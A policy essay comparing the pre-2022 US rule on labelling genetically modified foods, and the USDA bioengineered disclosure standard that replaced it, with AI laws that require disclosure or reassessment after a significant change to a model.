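# Disclosure triggered by significant change: the pre-2022 US rule on labelling genetically modified foods, and whether changes to AI models should trigger disclosure

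## What does it mean to tie a duty to disclose to a significant change?

A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to tell other people something about a product or an activity. Governments use such duties when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical. Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) call this method "targeted transparency" in *Targeting Transparency*. For example, the Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires calorie counts on American menus in the hope that both restaurants and diners will act to reduce obesity.

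Many duties to disclose apply all the time, but some apply only when someone has changed a product enough. For three decades, US law treated food from genetically modified (GM) crops this way. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency responsible for most food labels, expected a label to disclose a difference only if the food was "materially different from its traditional counterpart". The FDA still gives this test in its *New Plant Variety Regulatory Information*. Most GM foods did not differ in that way, so they carried no such disclosure. Compliance with a separate law on "bioengineered" food became mandatory on 1 January 2022.

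Several AI laws now similarly require the company that trains an AI model to publish information about it, or assess it again, after a "substantial" or "significant" change. The food rule is much older, and its record is a useful guide to whether such a condition can work for AI.

### The four parts of a disclosure duty

Anyone drafting a disclosure duty has to decide who must disclose what, to whom, and which condition, or trigger, brings the duty into force. In the menu case, the restaurant must tell the diner how many calories a dish contains, and the trigger is that the dish is on sale. Many other duties also apply whether or not the product has changed. *An Unlikely Policy Innovation*, a chapter of the book *Full Disclosure*, lists US federal rules from 1996 that require drug manufacturers to disclose the sodium in over-the-counter medicines and appliance manufacturers to disclose what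 their machines cost to run.

*Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (2024), a paper on how the EU's AI Act would require companies to disclose the use of AI, uses a longer checklist: who, what, when, where, why and how. The "why" matters even in a shorter list, because a duty can have all its parts and still miss its purpose. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, call this a specification gap, meaning that the law requires different information from what its stated goal needs. One of their cases is a California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. Someone who wants to know whether a particular document was used in training would need something else, such as a service that returns a yes or no for that document.

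A duty to disclose that depends on change also needs a baseline to compare the product with. It needs a threshold too, because almost every product changes a little all the time. A low threshold gives readers too many notices about trivial changes, while a high one may mean they hear nothing for years. The judgment that a change has passed the threshold usually falls to the maker, who knows the product best and has the most to lose if the answer is yes.

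### Product-based and process-based triggers

The main choice lawmakers face is between a process-based trigger, which depends on how a product is made, and a product-based trigger, which depends on the result. Suppose one company squeezes oranges and bottles the juice, while another boils the juice down to a concentrate, ships it, and adds the water back. Under a process-based trigger, the second company must put "from concentrate" on the carton even if nobody can taste or measure a difference. Under a product-based trigger, the second company doesn't have to disclose anything if its juice matches fresh juice, but the first company might have to if its oranges happened to yield juice with unusually little vitamin C.

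Depending on the choice of trigger, similar crops can face different rules. *Product, not process!*, an article in favour of product-based rules, gives the example of Clearfield crops, which survive weedkiller and include wheat, rice, sunflower and canola. Breeders produced this tolerance through tissue culture, induced mutations or the selection of natural mutants. These crops are not legally GM, but a similar plant that gained its tolerance through direct gene transfer is, and it faces a far longer series of risk assessments.

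*Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation* (Vengadesen, Abdul Aziz and Jones, 2025) cites an estimate that a gene-edited crop costs about $24.5 million and takes up to 14 years to reach the market if regulators treat it as GM, compared with about $10.5 million and less than five years if they treat it as conventionally bred. The paper classes the European Union, Malaysia, India, Australia and China as process-based jurisdictions, and the United States and Canada as product-based, but the division is not strict. Australia still uses a process trigger for work with modified organisms, yet in June 2025 the food standards agency it shares with New Zealand announced a new definition of GM food based on whether the food contains novel DNA.

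Critics of process-based rules have two good arguments. The first is that the rules can be hard to enforce, because if a laboratory edit is identical to a mutation that could have arisen in a field, an inspector cannot tell from a sample whether the breeder broke the rule. The second is that producers can evade the rules by switching techniques, which Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) warn AI lawmakers about in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*. EU law targeted crops altered by recombinant DNA techniques, which splice genetic material together. Wang and colleagues say seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations, with risks that may be as great or greater. That account is probably too neat, because breeders were irradiating seeds decades before the EU had any rules on GM crops. The law did create an incentive to avoid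 recombinant DNA techniques, but it may have done more to keep an old technique attractive than to drive anyone to a new one.

There are also arguments for basing the trigger on how a product was made. A regulator who looks only at the finished product may never study unintended effects in a plant that resembles its conventional relatives. An official review of Australia's gene technology law kept the process trigger partly for this reason, since it allows the authorities to watch products that have no history of safe use. Some shoppers also care about the method itself. Smith, in *The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard*, treats that interest as a subjective preference that sellers may serve voluntarily but that does not justify a mandatory label. Whether one agrees depends largely on what one thinks a label is for. A product-based trigger is enough if the label is meant to warn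 of effects on the eater, but it does not help people who object to the technology itself.

In AI, a rule that applies whenever a developer retrains a model, or uses more than a set amount of computing power to do so, is process-based, while one that applies when the model begins to behave differently is product-based. Wang and colleagues concede that computing power appeals to regulators because it is easy to define and verify. But they object that it is a poor proxy for harm, because a threshold can cover a harmless climate model and miss a program that spreads misinformation using little computing power. They would keep such technical triggers as a last resort, for severe and plausible risks that a rule about uses and outcomes cannot practically address.

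### What a GM food is

A GM food is food from an organism whose genes someone has altered by laboratory techniques. The definition specifies laboratory techniques because older forms of breeding also change DNA, though less directly. Seed companies began selling GM varieties of major field crops in the United States in 1996. According to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Adoption of genetically engineered crops in the United States, 1996–2025*, more than 90 percent of the country's corn, upland cotton and soybeans now come from such varieties. The most widely planted traits are herbicide tolerance and insect resistance, and many seeds combine the two. These traits help the farmer and are not meant to change what the shopper tastes or eats. Most shoppers encounter the crops only as ingredients such as corn syrup or soybean oil. Newer gene-editing methods complicate the definition because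 they can change a plant's existing genes without adding DNA from another species.

### What a deployed AI system is

A chatbot, or any other AI system in use, is built around a trained model. The model consists of weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. The developer can later adjust the weights again by training on a smaller set of data, which is called fine-tuning. The system also includes a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message, and filters that screen inputs and outputs. It may also include a search function, software tools, and a router that sends easy questions to a cheaper model. Customers use the system through an app or through an API, a connection that lets their own software send requests.

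A company can change any of these parts without changing the weights. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter to OpenAI models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not, so customers of the two services get different behaviour from the same model. They add that current legal obligations apply mainly to the model, though many changes happen in the parts around it. They call a change a silent update if it materially affects what users experience and the company does not disclose it.

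A model reaches the public through developers and deployers. The developer, which EU law calls the "provider", trains the model and supplies it. The deployer is a business or public body that uses the model in its own product or work, such as a bank that builds a customer helpline on it. The public includes people who talk to the helpline and people who never use the system but are affected by its results, such as a job applicant whose CV it has ranked. Wang and colleagues describe other firms that adapt a model for a particular field or build it into larger software, which makes it hard to say which company is responsible for which part of the behaviour. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose takes on the legal duties of a provider.

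### The comparison, and where it strains

With both GM food and AI models, a company changes a product in ways the buyer cannot see, and lawmakers must decide which changes are significant enough to require disclosure. Oil from GM soybeans looks like any other soybean oil. AI customers have a similar problem. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found that none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering a request is the one described in the published safety report.

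| | GM food label, US before 2022 | Duty on a changed AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who tells | The company that labels the food | Usually the developer |
| Whom | The shopper | Regulators, deployers or the public, depending on the law |
| What | The way the food differs | New documentation or a fresh assessment |
| Trigger | A material difference | A "substantial" or "significant" change |
| Baseline | The ordinary version of the food | An earlier version of the same model |

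The products differ most obviously in how long they stay the same. A food variety is fixed when the company sells it. If breeders alter the corn again, they create a new variety, but corn meal already sold doesn't change, so its printed label stays accurate for as long as the packet lasts. An AI service can change daily under one name. Abraham and Bucknall traced "deepseek-chat", the name under which the Chinese developer DeepSeek offers a model to other companies' software, through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A statement about deepseek-chat could have gone out of date within weeks, and a deployer who tested the model one month might have been running a different one the next without changing its own code.

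The effects also differ in kind. A changed food's effects on the eater depend mostly on its composition, and a laboratory can measure a fatty acid or look for an allergen. The effects of a changed model are behavioural, and depend on what people ask of it and what the deployer has built around it. Wang and colleagues point out that a general-purpose model has no single task to test it on, and that scores on standard tests are often only weakly related to performance in real work. Whether a change is material therefore varies from one customer to the next. An update that made a model curter in French would matter a good deal to a company with a helpline in Lyon, but a programmer in Ohio would never notice it.

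Comparing AI with a baseline is also difficult. Leicht, in *AI Is Not A Product*, argues that regulators can sensibly weigh a new product's downsides against those of an existing one when the two are alike, as with e-cigarettes and cigarettes, but that AI is supposed to change the world and will make some things better and others worse. This objection is weaker against a duty that compares a model with its own predecessor, since the two are at least the same sort of thing. But an update might still make a model better at programming and less likely to refuse dangerous requests, and a single verdict on whether the model had "significantly" changed would show neither.

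No published work seems to compare the American rule on GM food labels with the duties that follow a change to an AI model, so the comparison here draws directly on the two bodies of law. Writers have made several related comparisons. Shen and colleagues compare training-data disclosure with nutrition labels. The AI Now Institute's *What Does the FDA Do* takes the FDA as a model for AI oversight, but looks at its power to approve drugs before sale.

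The closest work is Yusoff's *Regulating High-Risk Technologies*, a 2025 article that compares Australia's gene technology law with the EU's AI Act and notes that writers on AI rarely use the terms "process trigger" and "product trigger". The article is about controlling risky technology and does not discuss labels. It also defines the terms slightly differently from the way that suits food labels. Yusoff says the AI Act has a product trigger because its duties begin only when a finished system is about to enter the market, whereas the Australian law applies from the first laboratory experiment. Under the definitions that suit food labels, the Act is partly process-based, because the European Commission's guidelines use an amount of computing power to indicate when fine-tuning has substantially modified a general-purpose model, whatever the effect on its behaviour.

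## What did the US rule on GM food labels require before 2022, and why did most GM foods escape it?

Until Congress passed a disclosure law in 2016, no federal statute dealt specifically with GM food labels. Companies followed the FDA's interpretation of a general law, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The agency had published that interpretation in May 1992 in its *Statement of Policy* on new plant varieties. Companies, academics and members of the public had been asking whether crops altered by recombinant DNA techniques would need approval or special labels. Calgene had already sought the agency's opinion on its Flavr Savr tomato, engineered to ripen better. In the policy, the FDA answered that it would treat such crops like any other new variety. The policy therefore covers ordinary hybrids as well as GM plants, but not food from animals or microorganisms.

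### The duties that apply to every food

Under section 403(i) of the Act, a producer must call a food by its common or usual name or, if it has none, by a term that describes it. New varieties normally keep the old name, so a tomato with a thicker skin is still called a tomato. A producer needs a new name only when the food has changed so much that the old name no longer describes it.

Section 403(a) prohibits false or misleading labels. Under section 201(n), a label can mislead by omitting a fact that is "material", either in light of what the label states or suggests, or because of what may happen to people who use the food in the usual way. The trade association NAMA gives examples from other foods in *FDA FOP Labeling Authority FAQs*. The FDA requires labels on reduced-fat margarine to state that it can't be used for frying, because it looks like ordinary margarine and cooks might assume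 that they can fry with it. Unpasteurised juice carries a warning because harmful bacteria in it can cause serious illness.

None of these sections mentions plant breeding, so the FDA had to decide whether the use of recombinant DNA was itself a material fact. It said it had never treated any other breeding method as material, even the use of chemicals or radiation to cause mutations, and it regarded the new techniques as extensions of the old ones at the molecular level. It also knew of no information showing that GM foods differed from others "in any meaningful or uniform way" or raised greater safety concerns as a class. It concluded that a breeding method is not "normally" material and that producers would not usually have to disclose it. The word "normally" allowed exceptions, but in every case the FDA described, disclosure depended on a property of the food itself.

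### How the test worked on a tomato and two oils

The FDA's main example was a tomato into which a breeder has introduced a peanut protein. The baseline is the ordinary tomato, which people with a peanut allergy can eat safely. The producer has to find out whether the new protein could cause a reaction in those people. For some foods, scientists know which protein is the allergen, and the producer can check whether that protein was transferred. For others they don't know, and the FDA thought it prudent for the producer to assume initially that the transferred protein is the allergen. If the producer cannot show that the protein is harmless to allergic people, the label must alert them, even if the tomato's basic taste and texture are unchanged. Without the warning, the label would be misleading because it would omit a possible consequence of eating the food.

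In this example, a doubt about safety is enough to require a label, and the producer needs evidence to avoid one. The breeding method makes no difference. The FDA noted that breeders could also move an allergen between species by protoplast fusion (merging plant cells after removing their walls), and a tomato produced that way would need the same warning. The warning would mention peanuts but need not mention genetic engineering.

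The example also shows a limit of the test, since a duty to disclose differences in the product is of little use when nobody can yet detect them. The FDA could deal with proteins from foods already known to cause allergies, but in 1992 it knew of no practical way to predict whether a protein new to the human diet would cause them, and it asked the public for ideas.

The peanut tomato was hypothetical, but the FDA did apply the test to cooking oils. When it learned during a consultation that a new canola oil contained more lauric acid, a type of fat, than ordinary canola oil, it required the seller to call the product "laurate canola oil". Similarly, soybean oil with more oleic acid than usual must be called "high oleic soybean oil". Susan Mayne, the head of the FDA's food centre, explained to a Senate committee in *Statement of Susan Mayne, Ph.D* (2015) that consumers can learn from the second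 name that the oil differs nutritionally from traditional soybean oil. Mayne added that a label generally has to disclose the difference in the food, not the use of genetic engineering. A conventionally bred crop with the same difference would fall under the same rule, so shoppers can't use the words "high oleic" to avoid GM crops.

The FDA's 1992 policy gave fairly careful instructions about what to compare a new variety with, but it set no percentage for how large a difference had to be to require a label, leaving that to judgment. For nutrients, the FDA asked whether the level in the new variety fell outside the range ordinarily seen in that species. For natural toxins, it advised producers to use the parent variety as a control and to grow, harvest and store both under the same conditions, because toxin levels vary with the environment as well as the plant's genes. For fats and oils,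 it asked whether someone had intentionally changed their composition, such as the ratio of saturated to unsaturated fat. A producer whose crop fell outside the usual range was supposed to consult the FDA, which would decide on the label case by case.

That judgment also depended on who would eat the food. Field corn makes up 50 to 75 percent of the diet of most domestic animals, and the FDA warned that a change in nutrients or toxins too small to matter to people might be very significant for livestock.

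### Where the phrase "significant alteration" comes from

The phrase "significant alteration" appears in a federal regulation on food safety, 21 CFR 170.30(f), though it is commonly used as shorthand for when the old rule required companies to label GM food. Since 1958 companies have needed FDA approval before adding a new substance to food, unless experts generally recognise the substance as safe. Many traditional foods and ingredients count as safe because people have eaten them for so long. Under 170.30(f), the FDA may review that status if a natural food with a history of safe use has since undergone "significant alteration by breeding and selection". In 1992 the agency cited the regulation to show that it already had the power to review new crop varieties, and added that it had rarely had reason to use it.

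The label test instead depends on whether the food is materially different from its traditional counterpart, so the two tests can give different results for the same food. According to Mayne, by 2015 the FDA had approved only one substance from GM plants as an additive in human food, an enzyme that makes plant cells resistant to the antibiotic kanamycin. The altered fats in GM crops had not needed approval because they were similar in safety to fats people already eat, but the canola and soybean oils still needed new names.

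The FDA's wording probably encouraged the confusion. The 1992 policy also uses "significant alteration" in passing, about nutrient levels, and a later FDA report on focus groups describes the label test as whether a food is "significantly different from its conventional counterpart". The material-difference test still applies to every food from a new plant variety, even though compliance with the newer disclosure law became mandatory in 2022. A GM oil with an unusual composition can fall under both rules.

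### Why so few GM foods needed a label

GM crops spread through the American food supply with hardly any labels. *Labeling Genetically-Engineered Foods* (Craig, 2017) gives a 2016 estimate that 75 to 80 percent of foods in the United States contained GM ingredients. Mayne testified that by October 2015 developers had completed more than 100 consultations with the FDA, covering more than 150 crop varieties. The FDA's web page on new plant varieties lists only two foods that had to change their names, laurate canola oil and high oleic soybean oil, but it gives them as examples, so there may be more. *Genetic Modification and Food Irradiation* (Noah, 2014), a law review article, found that the agency had not required an allergen warning on any GM food in the two decades since the first one went on sale.

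One reason is that the most common traits, insect resistance and herbicide tolerance, benefit farmers rather than consumers. The added gene usually makes the plant produce a new protein, but the FDA expected most new proteins to resemble ones that people already ate. The Environmental Protection Agency was responsible for the safety of proteins that kill insects. Refining can also remove protein from an oil, so the oil may differ less from its conventional version than the crop did.

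The FDA could still have treated the insertion of a new gene as a material difference in itself. It declined because it was considering GM foods as a class, and the class is very mixed. The varieties that went through consultation included papaya, squash, sugar beet and soybeans, with traits ranging from virus resistance to slower browning. Such varied foods are unlikely to share any "uniform" difference in composition, so the FDA was almost bound to find none. Its conclusion is still defensible, since a "genetically engineered" label would reveal little about the nutrients in a particular papaya. Under this approach, the agency would require labels only for individual foods with some unusual property.

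The agency repeated this reasoning in November 2015, when it rejected a petition from the Center for Food Safety, an advocacy group that wanted labels on all GM foods. FoodNavigator-USA's *FDA denies GMO labeling petition* (2015) quotes at length from the rejection letter by Leslie Kux, an FDA associate commissioner. Kux cited the Lenape potato, which breeders developed by conventional methods and later withdrew because it contained high levels of solanine, a natural poison. The potato shows that a rule limited to genetic engineering would miss some dangerous changes, although it does not show that genetic engineering has no risks of its own. Critics had also asked how seed companies could call their crops novel in patent applications if the same crops were ordinary for labelling. Kux replied that novelty in patent law does not oblige anyone to disclose how they produced a food.

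### Who decided whether a difference was material

The producer first judged whether a food needed a label. The law required it to sell food that was safe and properly labelled, but it did not need the FDA's permission to sell a new variety unless the food contained an unapproved additive. The 1992 policy gave producers flow charts, and each path through them ended in one of three results: the variety raised no concerns, the variety was unacceptable, or the producer was advised to consult the FDA, for example about a special label.

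Consultation was voluntary. The FDA (1997) described the procedure in guidance for industry. It began with informal discussions while the crop was still in development. The developer then ran its own tests and sent in a summary comparing the new food with the parent variety or other common varieties. FDA staff looked for unresolved problems, including problems with labelling, but did not conduct "a comprehensive scientific review" of the developer's data. Once the agency had found no problem with one line of plants from a particular genetic insertion, it thought other lines from the same insertion were unlikely to need a consultation unless they had a trait that raised a new concern.

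Mayne nonetheless called the process rigorous. The final phase generally took one to two years, the agency often asked for more data, and most if not all developers took part. Both descriptions can be true, because FDA staff can question a summary closely without checking the studies behind it. The laurate canola case shows that consultation could reveal a material difference. The process was less likely to catch a difference that the developer had not looked for or had judged too small to report. Kux pointed out that the FDA also relies on companies' own data when it reviews new food additives. However, a company cannot sell a new additive until the agency has approved it.

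In January 2001 the FDA proposed to make developers notify it before they sold a GM food, rather than let them choose whether to contact it. The proposal would not have changed the test for whether a food needed a label. Noah reports that it stalled and then disappeared from the government's published agenda.

Marden (2003), in *Risk and Regulation*, traces this light regulation to a deliberate policy of the Reagan and George H. W. Bush administrations, which wanted to protect America's lead in biotechnology. They told agencies to regulate the product rather than the process, to act only on verifiable scientific risks, and to use existing laws. In March 1992 the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, told the health secretary in a memorandum that the new policy responded to the White House's interest in the "safe, speedy development" of the industry. Some of the FDA's own scientists had doubts,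 and one in its compliance office questioned whether the agency had the data to equate GM foods with traditional ones.

These documents show that the FDA had economic as well as scientific reasons for its policy. They do not show that GM foods were different or unsafe, and the agency told Congress in 2015 that the evidence it had reviewed since 1992 supported the same conclusion. Marden's more telling criticism is that the FDA was inconsistent. It normally expected a company to establish that an altered ingredient was still generally recognised as safe, but it announced in advance that it would presume GM foods were safe. It had never issued such a blanket presumption for new hybrids of ordinary fruit and vegetables.

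### Whether shoppers' interest can make a fact material

Many people wanted to know whether a food was genetically engineered, even if the engineering had not changed the food. In *Alliance for Bio-Integrity v. Shalala* (2000), a coalition of consumer groups and individuals, including scientists and religious leaders, asked a federal court in Washington to overturn the FDA's policy. They argued, among other things, that the agency had interpreted "material" too narrowly and should have considered the widespread demand for labels.

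*Buying and Eating in the Dark* (Simpson, 2001) explains how the court rejected that argument. The judge first found that Congress had not decided whether materiality covers only safety or also consumer interest. Section 201(n), reproduced in IFT's *Labeling Biotech Foods*, requires officials to take omitted material facts into account "among other things", but it does not settle that question. Courts at the time deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law that it administered, and the judge found it reasonable for the agency to leave consumer interest out.

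The judge also doubted that the FDA would have the power to require a label if consumer demand were the only justification. If a food does not differ significantly from what it is sold as, a label that presented it as different would be misleading, even if shoppers believed in the difference. This argument is good against a label that hints at a hazard, but weaker against a plain statement that a food comes from a GM crop, which would be true, although some shoppers might take it as a warning. The court upheld the FDA's reading of "material" as reasonable, and did not have to decide whether the agency could have read the word more broadly.

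Two earlier cases about milk had also gone against mandatory labels. Both concerned rBST, a synthetic hormone that farmers inject into cows to increase their milk. In *Stauber v. Shalala* (1995, reproduced on animallaw.info), a federal court found that the FDA had not acted arbitrarily when it declined to require labels on milk from treated cows. In *International Dairy Foods Association v. Amestoy* (1996), an appeals court blocked a 1994 Vermont law that did require such labels, reasoning that consumer interest alone did not justify forcing companies to publish a statement about a method with no discernible effect on the milk. The Vermont ruling rested on the constitutional right to free speech, so it threatened any similar law, state or federal.

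Simpson thinks the milk cases should not decide the question for GM food, and argues that the FDA could have treated genetic engineering as a material fact. The hormone does not genetically modify the cow or its milk, whereas breeders alter the genes of a GM crop itself. But if a fact is material only when it affects the eater, altering a gene without changing the food's composition or safety is no more material than injecting a cow without changing its milk.

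The Center for Food Safety proposed a different test in the petition that the FDA rejected in 2015. According to Agri-Pulse's *FDA refuses to require GMO labeling*, the group set two conditions for treating genetic engineering as a material difference: it must alter the food's genes or molecules, and a sizeable share of shoppers must care about the change when they decide what to buy. Every GM food meets the first condition, and so does almost any new variety from conventional breeding. The second condition would therefore decide nearly every case, and regulators would need opinion surveys to apply it. Kux objected that many of the surveys in the petition used loaded questions. In one, respondents who wanted labels could choose the answer "Yes, I have a right to know what I am eating." Better questions could fix that, but the results would still change with public opinion, so an unchanged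 food might need a label one year and not the next.

The FDA's 1992 policy covered more than differences people can sense. It would have required a warning on the peanut tomato even if it tasted and felt like any other, and it applied to changes in an oil's fatty acids, which nobody is likely to identify by looking at the bottle. Members of Congress therefore described the policy too narrowly in *Congress Signed GE Labeling Letter* (2012), when they complained that the agency had limited "material" to changes people could recognise by taste and other senses, and called this a nineteenth-century approach to modern technology. The law review article *Reexamining the Labeling for Biotechnology in Foods* gives a similarly narrow account. The members' stronger objection was that the test gave no weight to reasons for caring about a food other than its effect on the person who eats it.

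Limited label space is also a practical argument for a strict test. When the FDA wrote its nutrition labelling rules in 1993, it left out some information relevant to a healthy diet because, as Simpson recounts, it feared that too much detail would make it harder for shoppers to use the facts that mattered most to public health. Two or three words about genetic engineering would fit on a label, but the same argument for including them would apply to every other production method that interested some shoppers. The FDA let companies disclose such methods voluntarily, as long as the statements were truthful and not misleading.

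### Salmon and irradiated food

On 19 November 2015, the day it rejected the general petition, the FDA approved a GM animal as human food for the first time, Food Business News reported in *F.D.A. stands its ground on the labeling of G.E. foods*. The animal was AquAdvantage salmon, an Atlantic salmon that AquaBounty Technologies had engineered to reach market size faster. US law treats DNA inserted into an animal as a drug because its maker intends it to affect the animal's structure or function. AquaBounty therefore needed approval before it could sell the fish, while a company with a new GM corn could choose whether to consult the FDA. Despite the stricter safety review, the FDA denied separate petitions to require labels on the salmon, according to a news report carried by the Genetic Literacy Project.

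Consumers Union, the advocacy arm of Consumer Reports, disagreed with both the FDA's view that genetic engineering is not in itself a material difference and the agency's definition of a material difference. The second objection is more fundamental. If the two sides had agreed on what counts as material, they could have argued about how the GM salmon compared with ordinary farmed salmon. Without that agreement, a critic could reasonably want to know which fish was which even if a laboratory showed that they were nutritionally identical.

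The FDA's position on GM labels looks least consistent when compared with its treatment of irradiated food. Irradiation exposes food to radiation to kill harmful microbes, and the FDA has long required sellers to disclose it. Supporters of GM labels ask why sellers must disclose one production process but not the other. Noah, who opposes mandatory GM labels, concedes that attempts to distinguish the two cases may be unpersuasive, but argues that the irradiation rule was the mistake. Noah largely blames the irradiation label for the food industry's reluctance to use an effective protection against food poisoning, and argues that a compulsory GM label might discourage GM crops in the same way.

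The FDA had misgivings about the irradiation rule too, and in 2007 it proposed to require the label only if irradiation had caused a material change in the food, such as in its taste, nutrition or suitability for cooking. That would have put irradiated foods under the same test as GM foods. When Noah wrote in 2014, the agency had still not adopted the proposal.

Noah's argument would make the policy consistent, but it does not resolve the legal issue. If the FDA could lawfully require disclosure of irradiation, the Act cannot rule out every label about a process, and the agency had more choice over GM labels than its officials implied. The two cases also differ in what shoppers give up. A shopper who avoids irradiated meat may lose some protection against illness, whereas the main benefits of herbicide-tolerant soybeans go to the farmer. Someone could therefore regret the irradiation label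 and still support one for GM food. In 2016 Congress took the decision about GM labels away from the FDA and told the Department of Agriculture to write a national disclosure standard.

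## What replaced the rule, and did the new trigger settle what must be labelled?

The standard Congress ordered in 2016 can require a label because of how the crop was altered, even if the food is no different to eat. Officials no longer had to ask whether genetic engineering was a material fact, but they had to decide how much altered material a food must contain to need a label, and how a company could show that it contained none. In 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that the Department of Agriculture (USDA) had dealt with refined foods unlawfully, and USDA is now rewriting part of the definition.

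### From Vermont's law to a national standard

Vermont, which had lost in court over its milk labels, passed a law in 2014 that required labels on GM food from July 2016. A national brand has little reason to print separate packets for one small state. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *USDA releases GMO labeling proposal using bioengineered language instead of genetically modified* (2018), many companies began to disclose GM ingredients to comply with Vermont's law and any others that followed, typically with words such as "partially produced with genetic engineering". Congress passed its own law the month Vermont's took effect, "to stave off a patchwork of state rules", according to Science 2.0's *The National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Law List Is Announced* (2018).

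The federal law told the Secretary of Agriculture to write a mandatory standard for "bioengineered" food and stopped the states from requiring their own GM labels. The ban on state labels covers more foods than the federal standard does. Judge Daniel Collins explains in the appeals court's opinion, *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025), that states may not require a label about "genetic engineering" of any kind, but the federal standard applies only to food that meets a narrower definition of bioengineering. A gene-edited food could therefore fall outside the federal standard, and states still could not require a label for it.

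USDA published its rule in December 2018, and compliance became mandatory on 1 January 2022. USDA (2018) stressed in the accompanying notice that the disclosure does not indicate whether bioengineered food is better or worse for health, safety or the environment. The FDA's older test, by contrast, required a label only when the food itself had some unusual property.

### The two halves of the definition

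A food is bioengineered if it contains genetic material modified in the laboratory with recombinant DNA techniques and the modification "could not otherwise be obtained through conventional breeding or found in nature".

The trigger is less purely process-based than people often assume. The first condition mostly concerns how the food was made, but the second depends on the result, which officials must compare with what a breeder or a chance mutation might have produced. Corn that carries a bacterial gene for an insecticidal protein meets both conditions. Wheat from which a laboratory has deleted a few letters of DNA is harder to classify, because an ordinary mutation might delete the same letters.

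USDA chose not to define "conventional breeding" or "found in nature". It thought techniques were changing too fast for any definition to last, and that the industry already understood "conventional breeding". It had asked the public whether patents might help, presumably because an inventor cannot patent something that already exists in nature. Most who replied disliked the idea. Some thought it would add complexity without making anything clearer, and one pointed out that nobody is obliged to seek a patent, so the lack of one does not show that something exists in nature.

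Leaving the terms open lets USDA deal with each new technique as it appears, but the rule gives a company with a gene-edited crop little guidance on whether it must disclose. USDA also said it would focus on the characteristics of the foods rather than on the technology alone, which is close to the product-based approach that Congress had seemed to abandon.

### Sugar from GM beet

The word "contains" in the first condition caused the most trouble, because refining can remove so much DNA that common tests no longer detect any. Before writing the final rule, USDA asked the public to choose between two readings of the law. It adopted the reading that a refined food with no detectable modified DNA does not "contain" any and needs no label. The other reading would have covered every food made from a bioengineered crop, however refined.

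Beet sugar shows how the rule works in practice. Sugar beet is on USDA's list of crops that exist in bioengineered form, so a company that refines beets has to keep records about them. The company can avoid the disclosure in any of three ways:

- It can show that its beets were not bioengineered.
- It can show that it used a refining process "validated" to make modified DNA undetectable.
- It can keep test results for the sugar itself.

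Suppose the company buys GM beets and chooses the second option. A laboratory tests sugar from its refinery and finds no modified DNA. The company can then sell sugar from that process without testing it again, and a sweet maker who buys the sugar can rely on the refinery's records and leave the disclosure off the packet. If a rival refinery makes the same sugar from the same beets but never pays for the tests, its customers have no such records and may have to disclose. Some people who commented on the draft had warned that certain companies would print the disclosure to avoid the cost of testing, so that similar products would carry different labels.

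The refinery is exempt from further tests only as long as it makes "no significant changes" to the validated process, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. This condition resembles the AI rules. The section on testing does not explain which changes are significant, so a refinery that shortened one filtering step would have to judge for itself whether its old test result still held. Congress had replaced a rule about material differences with one about methods, but the new rule still included a duty triggered by significant change.

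### The other thresholds

Pollen from GM corn can drift into a neighbour's field, and a mill can carry traces of one load into the next. USDA therefore allows each ingredient to contain up to 5 percent bioengineered material if its presence is accidental or technically unavoidable. It also considered 0.9 percent, which supporters said was more common abroad and closer to what consumers expect. It chose 5 percent because a lower limit might make it more expensive to grow and process GM and non-GM crops side by side, not because of any effect on people who eat the food.

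There is no such allowance for deliberate use. USDA rejected an option that would have let companies knowingly include a small amount, such as 5 percent of a product's weight, without disclosing it. A miller who deliberately blends 1 percent of GM corn into a flour therefore has to disclose it, while a miller whose corn has picked up 4 percent by accident does not. This makes sense if the law is meant to disclose what companies choose to do, but it would surprise a shopper who thought the label depended on how much GM material the food contained.

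USDA's list of bioengineered foods now has fourteen entries, among them corn, soybean, canola, a pink pineapple and the AquAdvantage salmon. USDA lists a food only if it is authorised for commercial production somewhere in the world and is legally produced for people to eat. When USDA wrote the rule, several countries had authorised bioengineered rice but nobody seemed to be growing it commercially, so USDA left it off. Companies can use the list to see which foods they need records for, but it doesn't settle whether a particular product needs a disclosure. For example, certain apple varieties are listed, but most apples on sale are not bioengineered. A company that knows its food is bioengineered must disclose this even if the food is not listed.

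The list also changes slowly. USDA reviews it once a year, and companies then have eighteen months to update their labels. In November 2023, USDA added insect-resistant sugarcane (*AMS Publishes Final Rule for Updates to the AMS List*, 2023), and companies had to comply from June 2025. That pace suits crops because they take years to develop.

The standard also exempts restaurants, the salads and soups that grocery shops prepare themselves, and certified organic food. Meat does not count as bioengineered merely because the animal ate GM feed. The standard does not cover foods whose main ingredient is a meat covered by separate inspection laws. A can of pork stew with GM sweet corn in it therefore needs no disclosure if pork is the largest ingredient, but a soup made mainly of broth and carrots, with some chicken, falls under the standard.

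Manufacturers with annual receipts below $2.5 million are also exempt. USDA justified this cut-off better than most of its other choices, because its estimates let critics see how much information the public would lose under each alternative. It estimated that the $2.5 million limit would exempt 74 percent of food manufacturers while removing only 4 percent of products and 1 percent of sales from the standard. A limit of $500,000 would have exempted 45 percent of manufacturers, and one of $5 million would have exempted 81 percent but removed 6 percent of products.

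### Present but undetectable

A group of retailers and campaigners, including the Center for Food Safety, sued USDA in July 2020. The retailer Natural Grocers, which had 162 stores in 20 states, tries not to sell GM products, and it counts refined foods from GM crops among them. It told the court that it was spending money to identify these foods and that a compulsory label would identify them instead. The label would therefore be useful to a business further along the supply chain as well as to shoppers.

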